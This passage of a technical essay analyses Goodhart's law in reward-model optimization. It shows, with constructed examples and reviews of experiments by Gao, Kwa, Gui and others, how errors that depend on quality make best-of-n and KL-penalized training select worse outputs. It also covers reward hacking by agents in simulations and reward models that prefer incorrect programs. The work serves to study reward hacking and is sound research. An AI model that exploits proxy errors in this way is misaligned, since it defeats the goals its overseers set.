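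| Selected fraction | Errors only in the band | Independent error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 37 percent | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Top 14 percent | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Top 5 percent | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Top 1.8 percent | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Top 0.5 percent | 0.36 | 1.23 |
| One in 2.3 million | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Limit | 1 | none |

Independence is a pessimistic assumption when selecting the top 37 percent, because the band reviewer scores every excellent output correctly. It becomes optimistic as selection tightens. In the band case, the average falls to about 0.31 near the top 3 percent and then slowly rises, so someone who stopped at 3 percent might wrongly extrapolate the decline to zero or below.

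The example also shows that greater accuracy can make selection worse. If the reviewer made the same kind of error, with a standard deviation of 2, on every output instead of only on those in the band, the top 1.8 percent would average 1.10 instead of 0.32. An output worth 2 is better than about 98 percent of outputs, but an accurate reviewer scores it exactly 2, and many middling outputs with large positive errors score higher. If the reviewer also made errors on the excellent outputs, some of those errors would be positive too, and the excellent outputs would need smaller errors to reach the top.

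### Unbiased proxies with no floor

In the band example, the average value of the selected outputs stays above the base mean even under strict selection, because the errors are concentrated on outputs of average quality. If the errors are concentrated on bad outputs, and value has no lower limit, this average can go to minus infinity as selection gets stricter, even though the proxy is unbiased at every value.

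Let V have a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and scale 1, so its density is ½e^(−|v|). The reviewer scores every output with V ≥ 0 correctly. For an output with negative value v, the error is v² − v or −(v² − v) with equal probability, so it averages to zero. If the error is positive, the score is v + (v² − v) = v², so an output worth −5 scores 25. If the error is negative, the score is also negative.

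Two kinds of output clear a positive cutoff t. Those worth at least t make up a share ½e^(−t) of all outputs and have an average value of t + 1. Those worth −√t or less, with a lucky flip, make up a share ¼e^(−√t) and have an average value of −(√t + 1). Since √t grows much more slowly than t, the bad outputs soon far outnumber the good ones. The average true value of the selected outputs is then close to −(√t + 1), which has no lower limit:

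| Cutoff | Selected fraction | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top 28 percent | 0.67 |
| 2 | Top 13 percent | 0.44 |
| 4 | Top 4 percent | −1.30 |
| 9 | Top 1.3 percent | −3.93 |
| 25 | Top 0.17 percent | −6.00 |
| 100 | One in 88,000 | −11.00 |

The earlier example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang also went to minus infinity, but so slowly that it hardly mattered in practice. Here the harm begins within the top 10 percent, and best-of-n with a few hundred outputs would usually return something very bad.

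The problem remains even if the variance of the error is limited at each value, because the same errors can be made rarer. So far, an output worth −5 always gets an error of +30 or −30, and the variance, (v² − v)², grows without limit as v falls. Suppose instead that an output with negative value v gets an error only with probability 1/(v² − v)², or with certainty if that expression exceeds 1, and a coin flip still decides the sign. Otherwise the reviewer scores the output correctly. An output worth −5 now gets an error of +30 or −30 with probability 1/900, so the variance is 30²/900 = 1. The variance is at most 1 at every value, and the error still averages zero.

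The share of outputs that are bad but lucky enough to pass is now smaller by a factor of roughly t². But before, they outnumbered the good outputs that pass by a factor of about e^(t − √t), which grows faster than any power of t, so the average true value still goes to minus infinity. The decline starts later, though, and someone who tested this proxy with a few thousand outputs would find it excellent. The average rises to about 6 when selection keeps one output in 1,800, falls to 0 at one in 35,000, and reaches −5.6 at one in 890,000.

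Both versions have light-tailed errors at each value, since each output has only two or three possible errors. Across all outputs, though, the error distribution is heavy-tailed, because the chance of an error above x falls roughly as e^(−√x). If errors with the same distribution were independent of V, Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues would apply, and the average value would return to the base mean of 0. Independence is an optimistic assumption here, though it still implies that strict selection is useless.

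When errors are light-tailed overall, assuming they are independent of value can predict the wrong direction for the effect of selection. Let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and again let the reviewer score outputs with V ≥ 0 correctly. For an output with negative value v, let the error be 3|v| or −3|v| with equal probability. If the error is positive, an output worth −2 scores 4. Outputs worth at least t make up a share P(V > t) of all outputs, while negative-value outputs that score at least t make up a share ½P(V < −t/2), which is much larger at high cutoffs. The top 1.1 percent by score have an average true value of −2.35. If the same errors were independent of value, the top 1.1 percent would average 0.75. As selection gets stricter, the average goes to minus infinity with the original errors and to plus infinity with independent ones.

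These examples show that dependence between the goal and the error can change the nature of Goodhart's law even when both have light tails. In the last example, V and X both have tails as thin as a normal distribution's and the proxy is unbiased, yet the dependence turns an unlimited gain into an unlimited loss. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the law when tails are light, which may be a fair summary of many jointly normal cases.

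A hard cap on errors would prevent this. If no output's score can exceed its value by more than B, every output that scores t is worth at least t − B, however error depends on value. But this guarantee is useful only when t − B exceeds the base mean, and few or no outputs may score that high. In the last example, a cap of 10 would barely affect the top 1.1 percent, since almost none of the errors there are that large.

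### Which mistakes reach the top

Bad outputs do harm only if their errors lift them to the top scores. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters by comparing proxies that misrank different groups of outputs. It measures an output's true value by its percentile among the base model's outputs, so an output worth 0.9 is better than 90 percent of them. The proxy score is a function f of true value that reorders the outputs but keeps the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

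They study the optimal model under the KL penalty λ described earlier. Its average true value is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/λ) du ÷ ∫₀¹ e^(u/λ) du,

where f⁻¹(u) is the true value of the output that scores u. Because f does not change the distribution of scores, proxies with the same λ also have the same KL divergence, so the comparison is fair. The factor e^(u/λ) gives mistakes at high scores far more weight than mistakes at low ones.

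In the "top c% wrong" test, the proxy ranks the best c percent of outputs in reverse order and everything else correctly. The highest score then goes to the worst output in that group, so very strong optimization ends at a true value of 1 − c, with c as a fraction. In the "worst c% wrong" test, the proxy reverses the order of the worst c percent and ranks the rest correctly. It overrates the very worst outputs but still ranks them below every output outside that group.

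Zhang and colleagues find that a proxy that misranks the best outputs may look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. A proxy that ranks only the best 10 percent correctly comes close to the best possible result at a moderate divergence, and performance is nearly optimal once the best 40 percent are ranked correctly. They conclude that a reward model can guide training well if it can rank high-quality outputs correctly.

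That conclusion depends on where the proxy puts the bad outputs. Consider a proxy outside their tests, which ranks 99 percent of outputs in the right order but places the worst 1 percent above all the others. It orders the good outputs perfectly among themselves. The formula of Zhang and colleagues gives the following average true values:

| KL divergence | Correct ranking | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed | Bottom 90 percent reversed | Worst 1 percent placed on top |
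|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | 100% | 75% | 75% | 19% | 98% |

The proxy that reverses the ranking of the bottom 90 percent of outputs gets only 19 percent of pairs right, yet strong optimization against it finds the best outputs. The proxy that ranks the worst 1 percent on top gets 98 percent of pairs right, but strong optimization against it finds the worst outputs. Reversing the top half produces as many wrong pairs as reversing the bottom half, but only reversing the top half reduces the gain in the limit, and it reduces it to zero.

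Assuming independent error can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. When the proxy reverses the order of the bottom 90 percent, the top 10 percent by score have an average true value of 0.95, because the errors, though large, affect only outputs that selection discards. If the same errors were independent of value, the average would be only 0.79. When the proxy puts the worst 1 percent on top, the top 1 percent by score have an average true value of 0.005, compared with 0.5 if the errors were independent. Stricter selection would then raise the average under independence towards 1, while the actual average would stay below 0.01.

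## Whether the independence theorems bound real outcomes

In the examples so far, the outcome was sometimes better and sometimes worse than it would be if error were independent of value. A theorem about independent error can therefore bound real outcomes only if we know something about how error and value are related. Knowing only the distribution of each can leave almost every outcome possible.

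### What the separate distributions leave open

Suppose true value V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reviewer's error X is two points on 1 percent of outputs and zero on the rest. Every overrated output scores at least 2 and no other output scores more than 1, so the top 1 percent by score are exactly the overrated outputs. Their average true value is 0.995 if the reviewer overrates the best outputs, 0.5 if the overrated outputs are random, and 0.005 if they are the worst. V and X each have the same distribution in all three cases, so their separate distributions don't determine whether the top 1 percent by score are the best outputs, the worst outputs or anything in between.

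| Selected fraction | Best case | Independent error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 0.9995 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

When the top 10 percent of outputs are selected, the three cases give similar results because overrated outputs make up only a tenth of the selection. At the top 0.1 percent, the independent case has recovered because the score still ranks the overrated outputs correctly among themselves. The worst case can't recover because no overrated output is worth more than 0.01.

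If errors have no upper limit, the range stays wide even under the strictest selection. Suppose V is still spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the worst output gets the largest error, the second worst gets the next largest, and so on, the score ranks all outputs from worst to best. The top 1 percent by score then have an average value of 0.005, compared with 0.70 under independence and 0.995 if the errors are assigned in the reverse order.

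The same construction works for any bounded V and any error without an upper limit. Because V is bounded, a very high score requires a very large error, so if the largest errors always go to the worst outputs, strict selection picks the worst outputs. The tail of X determines whether strict selection reaches the best value, a plateau or the base mean when the error is independent of V, but without independence that tail alone determines nothing about the limit.

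### Bounded errors

If the proxy's error never exceeds B, an output scoring t is worth at least t − B, whether or not the error is independent of true value. So if scores have no upper limit, the average value of the selected outputs grows without limit as t rises.

When we fix the selected fraction instead of the threshold, we also need a lower limit on the errors. Suppose X always lies between −B and B. The selected outputs have the highest scores, so their average score is at least that of the same number of truly best outputs. Replacing scores with true values changes each average by at most B, so the selected outputs are on average at most 2B worse than the best ones. More generally, this gap is at most the difference between the largest and smallest errors.

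In the example above, this difference is 2 and V only ranges from 0 to 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. If the reviewer added 0.2 points instead of 2, the top 1 percent would average at least 0.995 − 0.2 = 0.795. The average can fall almost that low. If the extra 0.2 points go to the outputs worth between 0.80 and 0.81, those outputs score above all others and the average is 0.805. Under independence, the average would be 0.975.

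It is hard to know whether errors are bounded. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that some earlier work defines an acceptable proxy as one that never differs from the true reward by more than a fixed amount. They found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy's error can be arbitrarily large in some situations, so the definition doesn't apply.

Capping the scores does not necessarily bound the errors in a useful way. Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart, which is true of the KL-penalized training they mainly study. But if we cap every score at 1 in the example with two extra points, the overrated outputs all score 1 and every other output scores less, so the top 1 percent are the same outputs as before. Kwa and colleagues also warn that a cap can introduce its own errors. For example, a stock-trading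 agent with capped rewards has no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### Failure under independence as a lower bound on failure

One could argue from Theorem 5 that if strong optimization gains nothing even when errors are independent of quality, it must also fail in reality, where the connection between them is probably harmful. A coauthor of the theorem wrote in a comment that the interesting part was showing that bad outcomes are possible even under independence.

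The theorem proves that comment's claim, which is only that bad outcomes are possible. This refutes the idea that errors are harmless as long as they don't favour bad outputs.

Some relations between error and value are more favourable than independence, so the independence theorems do not limit how well selection can work with real proxies. If error is an increasing function of value, selecting the highest proxy scores also selects the highest values, however heavy the error's tail. If the proxy is a positive value multiplied by a power-law factor, strict selection can triple the average value, whereas one would expect no gain if the error were independent.

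The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that huge overestimates are at least as common among bad outputs as among good ones. The tail-weight formula then puts the real limit no higher than the base mean. Anyone who uses Theorem 5 as a warning about a real reward model relies on this premise and needs separate evidence for it.

### The claim that optimization does no harm

Readers can also take false reassurance from the theorems if they conclude that optimizing a proxy will, at worst, bring no improvement. As the reader who worried about AI companies saw, this conclusion follows from the independence assumption and is not a general fact about optimization.

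Besides the weaker conditions already given for the floor, it is enough that a better output is always at least as likely to clear the cutoff. Write p(v) for the probability that an output of value v passes. Then

E[V | U ≥ t] − E[V] = Cov(V, p(V)) ÷ P(U ≥ t),

and the covariance cannot be negative if p never decreases. Independent error satisfies this automatically, because a better output needs a smaller error. An error that falls as value rises can satisfy it too, as long as it doesn't cancel the whole advantage of being better.

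But p can also decrease. In the worst case in the table above, the chance of scoring at least 2 is 100 percent for outputs worth less than 0.01 and zero for all others. p also decreases in the examples where the proxy is unbiased but has larger errors on bad outputs.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on imperfect rewards in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and studied language models that learn from human feedback. In each case the proxy correlated with the true reward over the behaviour of an original policy. For instance, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Optimizing the proxy without restriction led to a lower true reward than the original policy achieved. These agents did more than filter the original policy's behaviour, so the results don't test the floor directly, but they do show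 that it is unsafe to assume by default that optimizing a proxy will leave the true reward no lower than before.

The authors did not mean their theorems to be read as reassuring. One of them wrote that extremal Goodhart, where the usual relation between proxy and goal breaks down at high scores, is probably more important overall, but that they were not trying to model it.

### Light tails as a promise of success

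The summary at the top of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises against optimizing too hard if an independent error is heavy-tailed, but says that "if it's light-tailed you can go full speed ahead". Someone who finds that a reward model's errors are light-tailed, but overlooks the independence condition, will think they can optimize against the model as hard as they like.

The post's practical advice makes this mistake easy to make. It says that people who plan to use AI systems to generate and evaluate research should either have reason to believe the evaluator's errors are light-tailed or explain why dependence, or the biases of the training process, will work in their favour. A commenter who thought independence was a bad assumption replied that only the second half of this advice is left, and that it is almost no advice.

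The commenter's objection seems right. The explanation is still needed when tails are light, because unbiased errors with normal-like tails can drive the average true value to minus infinity if only the bad outputs have them. Anyone who relies on light tails also needs a reason to think that errors on bad outputs are not much larger than errors on good ones.

The printed statement of Theorem 4, which concerns KL-penalized training, can cause the same confusion. It requires V and X to be light-tailed, V to be unbounded and the distribution of U to be continuous, but it omits the independence assumption, which appears in the surrounding text. The theorem is false without that assumption. For example, let V and X be jointly normal with variances 1 and 4 and covariance −1.5. They satisfy every printed condition, but the best model under a penalty of strength λ changes the average true value by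 (1 − 1.5)/λ = −0.5/λ, which goes to minus infinity as the penalty weakens.

In the discussion of the post, one author expected that a theorem might hold under a weaker assumption, for example that errors are light-tailed at every level of true value. The authors later ruled this out by publishing the example with errors only on middling outputs. They concluded that when light-tailed errors lead to success, the success is fragile and happens "for the wrong reason", because it depends on the reviewer overrating good outputs as much as bad ones.

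### How realistic independence is

Nobody in these discussions argues that independence literally describes reward models. The authors called independence a strong assumption, and one of them described it as probably the biggest weakness of the post. The disagreement is about whether independence is a useful approximation for the errors that matter most.

One reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found the model too simple for most applications. The reviewer thought people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial smiling faces. An expert's opinion of a proposal is normally a good guide to its quality, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer didn't expect such effects to behave like independent noise. Another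 reader thought dependence was a much more likely cause of catastrophe than independent but heavy-tailed errors.

One author defended independence by arguing that an enormously overrated output probably got that way through very persuasive rhetoric, or by tricking a person into typing a huge number into the rating box. The author argued that such features should have little effect on true value in either direction. In the tail-weight formula, this claim means that w(v) is roughly constant.

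The two sides disagree about what an extremely overrated output is like. If the manipulation is like a confident tone, which a good plan can have as easily as a bad one, independence predicts the limit well. If only a bad plan needs to manipulate its reader, or if manipulating people is itself harmful, independence is optimistic. A commenter proposed a third possibility, elliptical distributions, in which V and X tend to be extreme together. In one example, the pair of t-distributed variables with a shared divisor, true value makes up a fixed share of even the highest scores. The author replied that such distributions could arise if every feature of an output affected both value and error, but doubted that this was as natural as independence.

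Another critic questioned the equation U = V + X itself, because it suggests that the proxy always contains the true value, with some error added. The critic pointed out that if U and V are unrelated functions, then X = U − V depends on V. Assuming independence is then optimistic at every fraction where it predicts a gain, as in the example of the reviewer who ignores the plans.

An author replied that the error term has a natural meaning when the proxy leaves out some part of true value, or when it includes something that isn't part of true value. These two cases have different consequences for independence. Let

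V = A + B and U = A + C,

where A, B and C are independent. A is the part of value that the proxy measures, B is the part it misses, and C is the irrelevant part of the score. The error is C − B. If the proxy misses nothing, the error is C, which is independent of V. But if it misses B, the error falls as value rises.

Suppose the true value is A + B and the score is A + C, where A, B and C are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The top 1 percent by score then have an average true value of 1.88. If the errors had the same distribution but were independent of the true value, the average would be 2.67. For normal variables, assuming independent error predicts too high a value whenever B, the part the score misses, varies, whatever the three variances are. This supports treating independence as optimistic when an evaluator overlooks something important. Selection still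 helps here, because it raises A on average and leaves the average of B unchanged.

Selection can do harm if what the proxy leaves out competes with what it measures. Kwa and colleagues cite *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), in which Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell study an agent with limited resources whose reward covers only some of the things people care about. The agent sacrifices everything that the reward leaves out. A commenter found this unsurprising, because the model assumes that improving one feature always makes another worse. That assumption seems strong for an agent that can still improve things by cutting waste, but more reasonable for one that has already made those improvements.

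The wide ranges at the start of this section support the view that, without independence, theory can justify any result if we know only the separate distributions of V and X. But a little more information about the proxy can be enough to give bounds.

### Theorems that do not assume independence

Theorems 1 to 3 of Kwa and colleagues concern only the scores, so they hold however X and V are related. Theorem 1 implies that if scores have a heavy upper tail, a model can reach any average score while staying as close as we like to the original model in KL divergence. The construction raises the probability of a score above some high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and keeps relative probabilities the same among outputs above t and among the rest.

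For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, which gives an average score of 1.5. If a model raises the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent, its average score rises to about 16.5, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.15. If it instead raises the chance of scoring above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000, the average is again about 16.5, but the divergence is only 0.0003. Raising the threshold further while keeping the same average makes the divergence as small as we like.

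Theorem 2 shows that light tails prevent this, because a small divergence then allows only a small change in the average score. Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which write a text one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text.

These theorems show that a model can have a huge proxy score at a negligible KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues describe such a model's true value as undetermined, and what more we can conclude depends on the tails of V. If V has a light upper tail, their Corollary 1 shows that the model's average true value approaches a level no higher than the original model's as the divergence shrinks, but the corollary gives no lower bound.

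Theorem 2 also applies to −V, so a light lower tail limits how far the average true value V can fall. If V lies between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the change in its average to the square root of half the KL divergence. For the model with a divergence of 0.0003, that is about 0.012 in either direction. So when the divergence is close to zero and V is bounded, the average can barely rise or fall, however the proxy error depends on V.

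If true value has a heavy lower tail, harm is possible even at a tiny divergence. Suppose outputs that score above a million have an average true value of −10 million. A model that produces one of them every 100,000 times loses about 100 points of average true value, although it behaves almost exactly like the original.

The theorems also don't show that training will find these models. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring models among many. With a fixed penalty, they think it more likely that the score and the divergence both grow without limit, which could let true value grow too. If developers cap the divergence, Kwa and colleagues expect true value to end near the base mean. A model can raise its score by making its exploits more extreme, but it must then use them less often or give worse ordinary answers. Once the average score is large, it loses less by lowering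 quality. This argument is informal, but it doesn't rely on independence.

### A calibration curve that never falls

Gui and colleagues give a condition that makes no assumption about errors. Let the calibration curve m(u) be the average true value of outputs at rank u, where u is the share of outputs that score lower. Their Theorem 3.2 implies that if m never falls as u rises, the average true value of the best-of-n winner never falls as n rises. Since best-of-1 is a random choice, that average is never below the base mean.

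The reason is a formula for the gain from one more draw:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dm(u),

where V(n) is the average true value of the winner among n. Every rise in the curve adds to the gain and every fall subtracts from it. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of the 101st draw depends mostly on the slope of the curve near the top 1 percent.

This conclusion is stronger than the floor and needs a stronger condition. With independent heavy-tailed error, for instance, the curve eventually falls, so more draws can make the winner worse, though never worse than average.

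Theorem 3.2 also shows that the best-of-n value cannot change direction more often than the calibration curve does. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger result for best-of-n and several similar methods. According to its Theorem 1, average true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative.

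The single-turn result is too general as stated. With the reviewer who gives two extra points to a random 1 percent of outputs, the best-of-n winner's average true value is 0.5 at n = 1, 0.88 at n = 14, 0.70 at n = 180 and 0.90 at n = 1,000. It rises, falls and rises again because the calibration curve drops sharply where the overrated outputs begin and then climbs a second time. The result is correct when the calibration curve itself turns at most once.

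Even then, the result doesn't rule out harm. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. If true value rises and then falls, the first n at which another draw stops helping is the best n overall, and if the winner at some n is better than a random output, so is the winner at every smaller n above 1.

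Using either result requires knowing the true value of enough outputs to estimate the curve near its top. Gui and colleagues show that no finite pool of outputs is enough to prove that the curve keeps rising beyond the size of the pool, and they advise against extrapolating. With a thousand labelled outputs for a prompt, one can estimate how best-of-100 performs, but not rule out a collapse at best-of-100,000.

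### Correlation and a limit on how far the model moves

Another kind of bound uses the correlation between score and true value, together with a limit on how much optimization changes the distribution of outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with true reward is r on the original model's behaviour. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when training penalizes chi-squared divergence from the original model.

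Let L be the ratio of an output's probability under the new model to its probability under the original. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of L over the original model's outputs. If we keep only the top 1 percent of outputs, L is 100 for those outputs and 0 for the rest, so χ² is 99.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, write out a bound of this kind. Measure V and the score in standard deviations from their original means, and let S be the average score after optimization. Then the gain in average true value is at least

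r·S − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − S²).

The two terms come from splitting V into r times the score and a remainder uncorrelated with the score. The first part rises by exactly r·S. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and in the worst case it is lowest where the new model puts more probability. The second term is the most this can lower V.

The table applies the bound to a proxy with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, and compares it with independent normal error:

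| Selected fraction | Average V with independent normal error | Lowest average V possible at this correlation | Correlation needed to guarantee a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Top 10 percent | 1.58 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Top 1 percent | 2.40 | −1.78 | 0.96 |
| Top 0.01 percent | 3.56 | −40 | 0.9992 |

Under mild selection, where Goodhart's law matters least, the correlation between proxy and true value is enough to guarantee a gain, with no assumption about independence or tails. When only the top 1 percent of outputs are selected, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 may pick outputs almost two standard deviations worse than average, if true value rises with the score among the other 99 percent and drops sharply among the selected ones.

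A limit on chi-squared divergence is much stricter than a limit on KL divergence. In the example for Theorem 1, increasing the threshold from 1,000 to a million lowers the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million. A chi-squared limit would therefore exclude the models that a KL limit allows.

This strictness also limits the bound's usefulness. A commenter under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* pointed out that the new model cannot be exponentially more likely than the original to reach any outcome, so the bound will probably be useful only if the original model is already capable. Liu and colleagues exclude models that do things the original never does. The correlation gives no information about such behaviour, so the behaviour's true value could be arbitrarily low.

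## What reward-model experiments show

An experiment can track a better measure of quality than the proxy as selection on the proxy gets stricter. If the proxy's error is independent of true value, the only result ruled out for certain is that the selected outputs are worse on average than outputs picked at random. Independent heavy-tailed error can make true value rise to a peak and then fall while staying above the random average, so seeing that pattern does not show that the error depends on value.

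This test works even though reward models score answers in arbitrary units, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. If the top-scoring answer is worse on average than a randomly chosen one, no change of scale can make the error independent of true quality.

### A gold reward that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported the best-known decline in 2022. They used a fixed reward model, the gold model, in place of human annotators. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized answers against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. The gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, then fell. For best-of-n, the usual measure of that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 10 at n = 60,000.

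The first part of this curve is what we would expect if value and error were jointly normal. In that case, the gain in true value at a divergence of K is a constant times √(2K), which always rises, always falls or stays at zero, whatever the covariance between value and error. Because the curve changes direction, the relation between proxy and gold reward must change at high scores. Independent errors with a heavy tail could cause this, as could a dependence that appears mainly among the highest scores.

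The gold model is only a stand-in for quality. A proxy trained on its preferences also learns its mistakes, and the experiment counts those mistakes as correct. The experiment can therefore show that a proxy departs from the gold model under strong optimization, but not any harm from errors the two share.

Proxies also make mistakes because they learn from limited data. Aouad and colleagues studied this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M, the number of comparisons in a proxy's training data, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192, averaged over 128 test prompts. With noise-free labels, a linear function of √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in this peak. The fit was slightly looser when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. This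 relationship implies that extra data helps slowly, because √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 when M grows 500-fold.

These measurements concern the height of the peak, so they don't show how error depends on value. The theory behind them is more informative. In its main construction, the proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The answers that a policy chooses then have the same average proxy reward as gold reward, so raising one cannot lower the other. Both level off once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons. If trained proxies used their data this well, scarce data would produce a plateau in gold reward. A fall in gold reward therefore suggests that the trained proxy scores its top-rated answers higher than its data justify.

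### From light tails to dependence

Kwa and colleagues asked whether heavy tails could explain the decline. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. The small model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but because of an outlier it was unclear whether the tail was heavy in the technical sense.

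Random tokens differ from the text a language model writes, so Kwa and colleagues also had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens and scored them with Starling. The scores again looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side.

Sampling reveals little about the most extreme scores, so the experiments also included a search for high-scoring sequences, using a method for finding text that breaks a chatbot's safeguards. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A model that gave this answer 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaved as before, would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. Keeping only the best one in 630,000 ordinary answers would gain far more at the same divergence. If the tail were heavy, rare high-scoring outputs could raise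 the average reward with little KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues argue that the scores look light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. (Two heavy-tailed quantities can add up to a light-tailed one, but they consider this unusual.) Their theorem predicts that optimization succeeds when error is light-tailed and independent of value. Because Gao and colleagues found a decline, Kwa and colleagues conclude that independence probably fails. On this account, outputs that score highly because of error tend to have features that people dislike, and independence was an optimistic assumption.

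Two other explanations are possible. A stronger search might find heavy tails in open reward models, since there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, too many to check. Or the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used might have heavy-tailed errors even if open ones don't. In that case, the decline could happen without any dependence between error and value.

Light tails and independence determine where true value ends up, but it can still fall along the way, as in the example of the reviewer who gives two extra points to a random 1 percent of outputs. Normal error would rule out such a dip, but 16,000 samples could easily miss a flaw that affects one answer in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues also had no gold scores, so they had to infer the distribution of the error from that of the proxy. Their conclusion is plausible, but a decline that stays above the base mean cannot settle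 it.

### Reward models that prefer incorrect programs

Programming and math tasks don't need a gold model, because a computer can check the answers. Gui and colleagues used a public collection in which four language models each answered a different share of the prompts, writing 32 responses to each prompt. The collection covers five tasks with about 500 prompts each: math problems, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), a broad knowledge exam (MMLU-Pro), Python programming (MBPP+) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Thirteen learned reward models scored the responses, giving 65 pairings of task and reward model.

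For each pairing, they compared how often the four highest-scoring responses were correct with how often all 32 were. If error is independent of value, the top four can only do worse through chance. They did better in 59 pairings and worse in six, all of them in programming:

| Reward model | Chance that a correct program outranks an incorrect one | Top four compared with all 32 (percentage points) | Best n | Correctness lost between best n and n = 32 (points) |
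|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |

A best n of 1 means that no amount of selection beat a random pick. Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern immediate decline, and it occurred with four reward models. The damage from selecting with the first three in the table remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For those three, independence was an optimistic assumption, however heavy or light the tails of the error were.

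Eurus and Skywork-Llama probably ended below a random pick too. Choosing between two programs only matters when one is correct and the other is not, which happens in at most about half of pairs. Eurus prefers the correct program 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, so best-of-2 can gain only about 2 points, less than the 5.9 points lost afterwards. Eurus's was the only one of the 65 pairings in which correctness rose and then fell by more than chance could explain, the pattern Gao and colleagues found.

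The first four models in the table prefer the incorrect program in more than half of all mixed pairs, so their failures aren't limited to the highest scores. If error were independent of value, a correct program would start one point ahead and outrank an incorrect one at least half the time. These models resemble the normal example in which error falls so steeply with value that better plans get lower scores.

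Starling-7B's scores for Llama's text also looked approximately normal to Kwa and colleagues. Its scores for programs may have a different distribution, since the two experiments used different kinds of text. Still, its result on programs supports their suspicion, because it shows that a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text while its errors on programs clearly depend on the programs' quality.

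The direction of the dependence varies with which language model wrote the answers. The four programs Eurus scored highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also helped with some language models' programs and harmed with others'. The same reward model on the same task can therefore make independence look pessimistic or optimistic, and a test on one language model's answers may not carry over to another's.

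Incorrect programs that reached the top four looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13 percent longer and more likely to run without a syntax error, define the requested function and include a description of what it does. These are associations, and Gui and colleagues don't claim that polish caused the high scores. If it did, polish would be a concrete counterpart to the confident tone discussed earlier.

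The experiments also included a simple rule that scores responses by verbosity, as a check on the method. The four responses it scored highest were correct less often than average on all five tasks. The method can therefore detect failures outside programming, which makes it more informative that none of the thirteen learned models failed there.

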